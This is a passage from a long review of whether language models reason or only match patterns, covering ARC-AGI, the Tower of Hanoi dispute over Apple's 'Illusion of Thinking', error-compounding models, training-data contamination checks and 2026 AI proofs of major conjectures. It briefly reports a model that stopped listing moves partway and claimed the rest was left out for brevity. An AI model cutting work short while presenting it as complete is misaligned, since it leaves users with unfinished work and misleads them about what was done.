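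GSM-Symbolic never said what score would count as genuine reasoning, which matters because its own results already showed reasoning models doing better. On questions lengthened by two clauses that affected the answer, GPT-4o scored 78% and o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored 94%. Companies have since moved on to much harder mathematics, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. It would be surprising if that model still subtracted kiwis from a total because the question described them as small. But FrontierMath doesn't directly measure whether irrelevant details distract a model, which anyone can check with a few hundred new questions.

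### Why the scores rose

Unfair tests could explain why earlier models scored badly even if the thesis was wrong all along. This explanation fits some of the lowest scores on ARC-AGI-3, as the effect of memory on GPT-5.6 Sol shows, but not the scores on the older tests. The foundation reported in March 2026 that even the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first.

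Chollet's explanation is that the thesis was roughly true of models up to GPT-4o, but that reasoning models are different. The clearest evidence for this comes from a very simple task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, gave models a list of equations such as a = b and b = c, with up to 144 variables, and asked whether two of the variables were equal. With its thinking mode off, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong about 4% of the time when the list stated the equality directly, 58% when it had to combine two equations, and about 85% when it had to combine three.

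This last figure is worse than chance, although Zheng and colleagues call it near-random. Random answers to a yes-or-no question would be wrong half the time. The right answer for any two connected variables is yes, so the model must have answered no for most of them, as one would expect from a system that looks for a direct statement and answers no if it can't find one. With thinking mode on, the same model's error rate peaked at about 1%. It is hard to describe the first result without something like the pattern-matching thesis, but that thesis doesn't easily explain the second.

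The remaining possibility is that the tests measured something other than reasoning, such as practice with the format. This clearly explains part of the rise on ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times the 2025 score of o3, a far larger model, which suggests that developers who target the test can make large gains on it without giving a model general ability.

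If practice explained all the gains, scores should have collapsed when the test format changed, and at first they did. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But part of that gap came from the memory settings, and two months later GPT-6 Astra closed most of it on the standard setup. Outsiders can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on thousands of similar games. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in early 2027, offers another chance to check. Its first scores, from before developers can practise, will be the most informative, provided that the foundation reports both setups from the start.

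Chollet's explanation fits the most evidence, though practice also raised the ARC scores. By that explanation, the thesis holds for older models but not for language models in general. Reasoning models are still neural networks that write one token at a time, so the claim that no such system could solve new kinds of puzzle was wrong. There is still a good case for the weaker claim that learning to predict text would not be enough.

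### What a perfect score leaves open

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 refutes the claim that language models can't win its games, but not the claim that they win by matching patterns, which is about how they win. Suppose a model that works out the rules would score 99%, and so would a model that had practised on enough similar games to match each new game to an old one. A score of 99% is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in either.

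The score is evidence against the pattern-matching claim only if a pattern matcher would have failed the tests. Chollet designed the tests on that assumption, and sceptics who cited the earlier low scores relied on it too. If they drop it now, those low scores don't support their view either. They could instead broaden "pattern matching" to include discovering the rules of an unfamiliar game by experiment, but the term would then cover much of what people usually mean by reasoning.

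The games can still distinguish the two hypotheses when every model wins, because the number of moves still varies. An experimenter could rate each private game beforehand for how closely it resembles published games and how complicated its rules are. A model that matches new games to old ones should need more moves as the resemblance falls, even when the rules are simple. A model that works out the rules should need more moves as they get more complicated, whether or not the game looks familiar.

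## The 2025 dispute over reasoning models and scaled puzzles

ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple instead used puzzles with simple rules and made them larger until reasoning models failed. Critics soon replied that the experiment measured something other than reasoning, such as how long a list a model can write without a mistake.

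### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because exam scores had become hard to interpret. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better. One possible reason is that the 2024 questions were in the training data. With puzzles, the researchers could control the size and have software check every move. Besides the Tower of Hanoi and Blocks World, they used two others:

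- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers, *n* of each, swap ends of a row with one empty space. They can slide or jump forwards but never go back. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing.** Several actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The Tower of Hanoi's solution grows fastest as the puzzle gets larger. The player has to move all the smaller discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move all the smaller ones again to put them on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs. But each move is easy to choose. On every other move, the smallest disc goes to the next peg in a fixed rotation. On the moves in between, only one legal move leaves the smallest disc where it is.

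Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times. It could write up to 64,000 tokens but couldn't run code. It had to list every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also tested o3-mini.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right answer early and then tried wrong ones. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

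As the puzzles got larger, the reasoning models at first wrote longer thoughts. Near the size where they began to fail, their thoughts got shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. This shortening was strongest in o3-mini.

The researchers also put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers found this surprising because following a method should be easier than finding one. The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave a complete procedure, but the Checker Jumping prompt only described a search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. The model still had to do the searching, so the Checker Jumping result is weak evidence about whether models can follow instructions.

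### A reply that its author called a joke

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), came within days. Lawsen attributed the failures to the experiment's design and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing.

One objection was about the length of the solutions. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 discs and about 82,000 for 13, and the 13-disc solution is over the limit. Someone who repeated the experiment had seen a model's output stop partway, with a note that the pattern continued and that the rest was left out to keep the answer short. Lawsen argued that such a model understands the solution and chooses not to write it all out.

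Another objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A three-person boat can't get six or more pairs across under the rules, but Apple had used one for puzzles of that size and counted every answer as a failure. Lawsen added that models had lost marks for correctly recognising this, but quoted no output in which one did so.

Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens.

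The reply has weaknesses, some of which Lawsen acknowledges in it. Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable result. An early version assumed that models rewrote the entire list of moves at every step, which would have used up the tokens at six or seven discs. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. With the error corrected, models would run out of tokens at about 12 discs, but most had failed before nine. Lawsen then suggested that models misjudge their own limits and stop too soon. The program is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorised the code.

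The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called the paper a joke filled with errors. Marcus used this to dismiss the paper in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the paper's objection about River Crossing was correct.

### Apple's revision and a Spanish replication

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They acknowledged only indirectly that these River Crossing puzzles had no solution, writing that larger ones need a bigger boat, which changes the structure of the puzzle. They also said that the main finding still held, because models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves.

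They had a good answer to the objection about length. Models began to fail at seven or eight discs, where the shortest solutions take only 127 and 255 moves. The first illegal move usually came well before the end, and a model that makes one after 50 moves hasn't run out of room.

They also tested whether random picks caused the collapse. The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. The researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 again, always picking the most probable token. It solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18% when the picks were random. Random picks therefore didn't cause the collapse. But the most probable move can also be a mistake, so this experiment doesn't rule out an accumulation of errors.

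Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. Gemini never had to write a long list of moves, but still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four discs. The copies mostly made legal moves, but went back and forth without finishing.

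This is good evidence that the length of the answer wasn't the main problem. It doesn't show that Gemini couldn't reason about the puzzle, because eight discs still require 255 correct moves, however many prompts the moves are spread over. The short prompts also made the task harder in one way, because a model that starts from the middle has to infer how far through the solution it is.

The results on River Crossing were very different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four. This takes 197 crossings but no search, because one pair can take another across, come back for the next, and repeat this until everyone is over, without separating anyone from their own agent. Gemini had the most trouble with only five pairs and a boat that holds three, because that puzzle has very few solutions.

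Gemini carried out a simple routine for almost 200 moves but failed at a 255-move puzzle whose position is harder to track. The number of moves alone is therefore a poor predictor of how difficult a puzzle will be for a model.

### How small errors multiply

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, regardless of earlier moves, and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* moves with probability *pⁿ*. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it completes the 1,023 moves for ten discs about 36% of the time.

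| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% | Solved at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

The column for 99% looks much like the collapse that Apple reported, even though the calculation assumes the model is equally accurate on every move. Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so a score can fall from 73% to 8% when three discs are added. A sudden collapse therefore doesn't show that a model's method has stopped working.

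*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation. It kept the number of discs at ten and varied how many moves the model had to list. The discs had labels in random order, so a memorised list wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the list got longer, and the curve fitted a formula for small random errors that add up. Other explanations might fit the curve too, but the number of discs can't be the cause of the collapse because it never changed.

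The same arithmetic explains why the first errors came so early. Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten discs, the first illegal move typically came at around move 100, a tenth of the way through. They correctly argued from this that the models weren't running out of output space, but a constant error rate would also produce this result. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong makes its first mistake at move 100 on average, and this hardly changes if the puzzle is ten times as long. With eight discs, the first error came at around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error rate of about 2%.

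It also makes sense that supplying the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. If a model already has the method but sometimes makes mistakes carrying it out, supplying it again won't prevent those mistakes.

But a constant error rate doesn't explain why models write less reasoning about larger puzzles. It also may not explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. One such run is weak evidence, because at a 1% error rate the first mistake comes within 50 moves about 39% of the time. If it happened in most of the 25 runs, chance would be a poor explanation.

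River Crossing is the biggest problem for this account. With three pairs, Claude's first error came as early as the fourth of 11 crossings. That is far too early to be explained by an occasional slip, and suggests that Claude hadn't found a solution. This is Apple's best evidence of a failure to reason, but it applies only to particular models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat, the size Apple used for three pairs.

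### How far a model can get

Turning the formula around gives the number of steps a model can complete. If it succeeds with probability *s* over *H* steps, then *pᴴ* = *s*, so

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, *H* is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A gain of less than one percentage point can make the feasible task ten times as long. In the Tower of Hanoi, that adds only about three discs, so a large improvement can look small on Apple's charts.

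Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a task that requires no planning. They gave models the procedure and all the information they needed, including a list of common words, each with a number attached. They then named words one after another and asked for the running total. When answering without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but got the total wrong more than half the time within 15 turns.

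The model's error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. Ordinary models made more mistakes on the next turn when the record contained more wrong totals, as one would expect from systems trained to continue a text in the same style. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on did not show this effect. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes, or they may simply have relied less on their earlier answers.

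The researchers then gave the models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. These results contradict any claim that such models cannot carry out long procedures, but adding numbers is easier to keep track of than moving discs, and a model can add the numbers in any order.

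### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

1. Each call to the model asks for one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
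3. The software discards any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, because such replies are often wrong.
4. It asks again until one answer has three more votes than any other, then uses that answer for the next call.

Voting works well when mistakes are rare and independent. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, a lead of *k* votes picks the right answer with probability

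1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

Suppose the model is right 99.9% of the time. With no voting, it has practically no chance of getting a million moves right. With a lead of two votes its chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is about 99.9%.

This shows that a language model can choose each move accurately enough even in a very large puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate per move hardly changed as they added discs. But people chose the strategy and divided up the work, and ordinary software counted the votes. The researchers say they tested execution and did not test the ability to work out a strategy.

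Voting doesn't help if the model keeps making the same mistake, because more votes only make the wrong answer more likely to win. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this problem in Checker Jumping, even though they gave models the best strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly, and with up to 12 discs, it got no move wrong more than 8% of the time. In Checker Jumping, it got nearly every move right but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

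Different models had trouble with different moves in Checker Jumping, so the puzzle alone didn't explain the difficulty. Asking a model to look eight moves ahead often helped it notice that a move led nowhere. This let o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers a side, which take 195 moves, while asking for one move at a time had worked only up to 11 a side. A single error rate describes the Tower of Hanoi fairly well but doesn't fit Checker Jumping.

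### Longer chains in 2026

Several studies from 2026 found that models still fail as problems need more steps. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as turning one arrangement of items into another with a fixed set of operations. Without tools, the models' accuracy fell below 50% once a task needed somewhere between 19 and 31 operations.

Their results for GPT-4o suggest that its error rate per operation rises as it works through a problem. It solved 78% of problems that needed ten operations. At a constant error rate, it would have solved 47% of those that needed 30 and 29% of those that needed 50. It actually solved 34% of the 30-operation problems and less than 10% of those that needed more than 50.

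Guo and colleagues blame the attention mechanism, which they think loses track of the current state as the text grows. Their evidence is incomplete. They measured how much more thinly attention was spread as problems got deeper, and they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. Problems that need more operations are also harder to solve, so some of the failures may come from the search for a solution.

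Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tried to rule out accumulated errors by testing one step at a time. Their models had to reconstruct a hidden logical formula, term by term, from examples of its output. Before each step, the researchers supplied all the earlier terms, so previous mistakes couldn't affect the next one. Accuracy on the next term still collapsed as the formula grew, although frontier models reached longer formulas than small models before this happened.

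This is better evidence than another long list of moves, but each step was longer than the last. To find the next term, a model first has to remove the effect of every earlier term from every example, so small errors can still multiply within a single step.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine kinds of puzzle. They hypothesized that accuracy should fall gradually as puzzles grow if models really reason, and collapse if they match patterns. Accuracy often fell by more than half past a certain size, which they took as a sign of brittle shortcuts. But their paper also contains the formula for multiplying errors, which predicts a collapse in the Tower of Hanoi for any system that makes occasional mistakes, so a sudden fall doesn't show which hypothesis is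 right.

### The argument over tools

Models do much better on these tasks when they can write and run code. The models that Guo and colleagues tested scored 76% to 94% on rearrangement problems with tools, and 17% to 42% without them. Koplow and colleagues found that code prevented the collapse in their test, even for small models.

Shojaee and colleagues defend not allowing tools on the grounds that solutions to their puzzles are well known, so a model could copy a program without understanding the problem. They compare the objection to a student's complaint about doing integrals by hand when software can do them. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands. They also cite Searle's Chinese room to argue that a system can use tools well without understanding, though Searle's argument would apply equally to a model that solved the puzzle without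 tools.

The researcher Lawrence Chan reproduced some of Apple's results for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. The Decoder quoted him asking why people should judge a language model by itself when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter and internet access.

Apple's rule suits claims about the network alone, and Chan's question suits claims about the whole system. A model that can't solve the ten-disc puzzle without tools may still be able to manage a warehouse with them. Reciting a famous program doesn't show that a model could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

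One test should satisfy both sides. Shojaee and colleagues accept that tools become valuable when no known program solves the problem and the model has to develop one. A tester could therefore invent a puzzle, check that it has a solution, and ask the model for a program that solves it at any size. Running the program would show whether the model had found a general method, and the model wouldn't have to list a thousand moves.

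### Reasoning, execution or patience

The Tower of Hanoi mostly tested exact execution. Models could write a program to solve the puzzle and usually chose the right move, but they couldn't make hundreds of moves without a mistake, even when given the algorithm. This limitation refutes any claim that they followed the algorithm as dependably as a computer would. However, a system that reasons and sometimes slips would also collapse on long puzzles, so the result is weak evidence for the pattern-matching thesis.

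Models' unwillingness to write long lists probably explains some failures at the largest sizes, and perhaps the shorter reasoning, but it can't explain most of the failures. A model that gives up leaves its list unfinished, whereas the models Apple tested made illegal moves early on, and Gemini failed even when it had to write only a few moves at a time. Testers could easily distinguish giving up from making mistakes by reporting unfinished answers and illegal moves separately. *Lost in Context* (2026) also uses the Tower of Hanoi to study "context anxiety", including how much effort a model expects a task to take.

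The smaller River Crossing and Checker Jumping puzzles are better tests of reasoning because the solver has to look ahead. Some models clearly failed these puzzles in 2025. But newer models solved some of them or much larger ones, at times with help from the prompt, so the failures don't show a fundamental barrier. Bubeck's statement that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have the problem fits this trend, although any system with an error rate above zero will fail if the puzzle is long enough.

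None of these studies gave the same puzzles to people. Sinha and colleagues write that people usually get better at a task with practice, but they didn't measure this. At five seconds a move, writing out the solution for ten discs would take about 85 minutes, and many people would probably make a mistake. A fair comparison would give people the written rules and a blank page, with no pegs or discs to show the current position. It would also have to count one wrong move as a complete failure, as Apple did for the models.

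## "It was in the training data" as an answer to every success

People who think language models only match patterns have to explain the models' successes, just as people who think the models reason have to explain their failures on large puzzles. The usual explanation for a success is that "it was in the training data". This is often correct, and it is hard to rule out because the leading companies don't publish their training text. But "it" can mean several things, and the vaguer meanings are much harder to refute.

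### Four meanings

Suppose a model works out that a tap running at 8 litres a minute fills a 240-litre tank in half an hour. A sceptic who says that this was in the training data could mean any of the following:

- **The item.** The training text contained this question and its answer.
- **A close variant.** It contained the same question with different numbers, names or wording.
- **The method.** It contained an explanation of how to divide an amount by a rate, but no question like this one.
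- **The ingredients.** It contained the facts and techniques that the answer needs, such as division and the meaning of "litre", but nobody had put them together in this way.

Anyone with access to the training text can search it for the item or a close variant. Without access, a sceptic can still predict that the model will do worse on new questions. Whether the training text contained the method for solving the item is also a factual question, though people may disagree about what counts as the same method.

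A model's training data always contains the ideas that its successful answers draw on. If that shows the model only recombined its training text, then Charles Darwin only recombined his sources when he developed the theory of natural selection, since he drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population, Charles Lyell's geology and the experience of pigeon breeders.

They also don't explain how anyone found the right combination. Suppose a proof uses 20 known results in a particular order, chosen from 1,000 that might be relevant. There are 10⁶⁰ such sequences. Ten thousand programs, each trying one sequence a second, would try about three billion in 88 hours. A system that finds the proof in that time must therefore be very good at ignoring bad combinations, which is the ability the two sides disagree about.

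### Searching the training text

A few models have fully public training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched that data for every stretch of text that the models reproduced word for word. Their largest model was OLMo 3 32B, whose training text contains about six trillion tokens.

When the researchers prompted models with ordinary sentences, the longest stretch that an output shared with the training text averaged 13 to 18 tokens. Prompting with the opening of a training document raised this to between 25 and 32. At most 3 in 10,000 outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more when the prompts were ordinary sentences, compared with 14 to 52 in 10,000 when they were openings from the training text. With no prompt, models often copied as much as they did with those openings, but most of the copied text was licences,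 code and templates.

These models rarely copy long passages in response to an ordinary sentence. Short matches are weak evidence for or against copying, because people also write sentences that appear in the training text. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, 826 occurred whole in OLMo 3's training text.

Word-for-word searches also miss reworded test questions. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on such questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on several popular tests. The usual check for overlapping strings did not detect the reworded questions. They also found that two public training sets overlapped with 8% to 18% of HumanEval, a standard programming test.

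If the training text is secret, researchers can show a model part of a test question and check whether it can complete the rest. Mingqi Wu and colleagues did this in 2025 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from Alibaba, using the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a popular test. The model completed 55% of the questions word for word and correctly answered 54%. On a test published after the model's release, it completed none. This is very strong evidence of contamination, and it undermined several papers that had reported surprising gains in reasoning from training Qwen models and testing them on MATH-500.

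### Writing new questions

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 school maths problems that matched GSM8K in difficulty, number of steps and size of answers. A model that had memorised GSM8K should therefore do worse on GSM1k.

Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization was partly responsible. But the leading models' scores dropped little or not at all, and all the models could solve many problems that nobody had published.

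The same gap can imply very different amounts of memorisation. If a model knows a share *c* of the old answers by heart and otherwise scores *a*, its score on the old test is *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*. Its score on the new test is just *a*, so the gap is *c*(1 − *a*). An eight-point gap therefore implies:

| Score on new questions | Share of old answers memorised |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 82% | 44% |
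| 90% | 80% |

A model that scores 95% on new questions can gain at most five points by memorising old ones. A small gap between its scores on old and new questions therefore doesn't show that the old ones were absent from its training data. But memorising the old questions can't explain its score on the new ones.

In March 2023 the engineer Horace He made a similar comparison by date, giving GPT-4 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the two sets were equally hard and the ten successes fell at random among the 20 problems, all ten would be in the older set about once in 185,000 tries. For those problems, the result strongly supports the sceptic's explanation that GPT-4 relied on memory.

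Later models passed tests of the same kind. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But even a recent test can include problems similar to ones the models may have seen in training. When the 2025 AIME came out, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos found near-copies of several of its questions already online.

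The last technique is to edit a familiar question so that the old solution no longer works. Kaixuan Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 with 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The reasoning model o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the edited versions, and some models applied the original method even though it no longer worked. Some of the edited problems were also harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. The wrong answers are better evidence than the scores, because answering the original question instead of the edited one shows that a model is relying on memory.

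### Answers or procedures

When a model solves a new problem, researchers can estimate which training documents contributed to its answer. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. They ranked documents totalling 2.5 billion tokens by their influence on answers to factual questions and simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line.

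The answer to each factual question depended mostly on its own set of documents. A document that influenced the answer to one maths question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type, even though the numbers were different. The answers to factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. For maths questions, the figures were 7% and 0%. The documents that influenced the maths answers often showed how to reach a solution using a formula or code.

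This is good evidence that the models had learned a method from many examples instead of looking up answers. The maths was easy, and the documents were only a sample of the training text, so some answers may have been in the rest. But that wouldn't explain why the same documents helped with different sums.

Influence scores are estimates, but other researchers have changed the training data and measured the result. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models were trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms, different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that starting with such data also improved later training on language, code and maths. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something more general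 than answers.

It can still be hard to tell from a single result whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning models partway through their written work and asked for the answer at once. In English and several other widely used languages, a 32-billion-parameter model got about a fifth of school maths problems right before writing any steps. It might have solved them internally or remembered them, since the problems were translated from GSM8K. The researchers concluded that memorisation played some part but didn't account for everything. On harder competition problems, early right answers almost disappeared.

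Sceptics are often right that the method was in the training data. But pupils also learn school maths by learning a method from worked examples and applying it to new numbers. Learning this way is evidence for the pattern-matching thesis only if the thesis predicts that models will fail where good pupils would not.

### Navier–Stokes and the debt to two Spanish mathematicians

In 2026 AI systems proved several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. The proofs could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them before, so a sceptic has to argue that the method or the ingredients were.

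The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that this can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, writes that about 10,000 AI agents explored many approaches in parallel, and that the proof checker Lean verified the result.

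Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa devised the strategy for this kind of proof. The mathematician Terence Tao explains it in general terms in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* (2026). The equation of motion has the form N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f is the outside force.

1. Start with a smooth, slowly varying flow, so that N(u_lo) = f_lo.
2. Add a rapidly varying correction u_hi, chosen so that N(u_lo + u_hi) − N(u_lo) is nearly zero. The change then needs hardly any extra force.
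3. Let the slow flow amplify the correction shortly before the blow-up time.
4. Repeat with faster and faster variations. In the limit, the flow blows up while the force stays smooth.

In a separate post, Tao (2026) noted that earlier work on similar equations had needed a rougher force. In August, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended the method to smooth forces for several simpler equations, with extensive help from language models. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tao wrote that their variant had "a high likelihood" of extending to Navier–Stokes.

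Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made this possible, and thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. The president of the Royal Spanish Mathematical Society said in El Debate's *Los matemáticos, ante la resolución del problema Navier-Stokes* (2026) that AI will always depend on people, and that this is "very obvious" in this case. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) complained that OpenAI's system hadn't properly cited the work behind the approach.

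Buckmaster also raised a question about contamination. He and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He says OpenAI began its successful attempt after hearing about their work, and that he asked whether the company had trained on their sessions and got no clear answer. He does not claim to know that it did. According to Live Science, OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his recent prompts could not have influenced its model. If the drafts had been in the training data, the model would have had a close variant of the solution. Outsiders can't check whether the drafts were there without OpenAI's records.

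Even if OpenAI's account is correct, this case is the best example for someone who says that the ingredients were already in the training data. The overall strategy was public, and an expert could see where it was heading. The model still had to find the missing steps, and Lean would have rejected the proof if any of them had failed. Anyone who calls the model's proof recombination should say the same of Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, which started from the same work.

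### A strange new code

The Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case for the sceptic. It implies that for many optimisation problems, computers can't efficiently find solutions even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless a large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. OpenAI released a proof in October, along with several hundred other results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years.

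Proofs in this field often rely on a code, a way of writing information so that a checker can detect errors by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". It was neither of the two codes she called familiar, the long code and the short code. She thought a more natural proof might exist using a third code.

She sent this message on the evening of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. Someone may yet find a precursor to the code in older work. But she knew the existing codes well and compared the new one with them, which is a much better test of novelty than checking the wording of the proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result as rumours of the AI proof spread. People were making progress too, but that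 doesn't mean they were about to invent the same code.

Another of the October results answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Aaronson says the answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. A system that only repeated the opinions in its training text would have given the wrong answer.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November, implies that a simple estimate gives the number of primes up to *n* with an error of roughly the square root of *n*. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of where the ideas came from, so some of them can be traced.

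The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov about a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. In the simplest case, a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*, and more repeats give a tighter bound.

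A polynomial's repeated zeros show up in its derivatives, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in that way. Alpöge combined two ideas in a simpler setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the primes. Claude then proposed imitating the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It suggested a chain of length √X for a weighted count of primes up to X. Alpöge thought this one line would astonish other mathematicians, and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

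By this account, the strategy was based on a known one, a person chose the direction, and Claude supplied a step that the person hadn't thought of. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so he isn't a neutral witness. A record of the prompts and replies would show who contributed what.

Forecasts are another way to test the claim that the ingredients were already there. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasters on the site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s, and that shortly before it appeared they expected one in about 2035. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date. Still, anyone who thinks that available ingredients explain the proof should be able to predict which conjectures will be settled next and which won't. If the ingredients are obvious only after each success, their presence explains very little.

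### Proof and understanding

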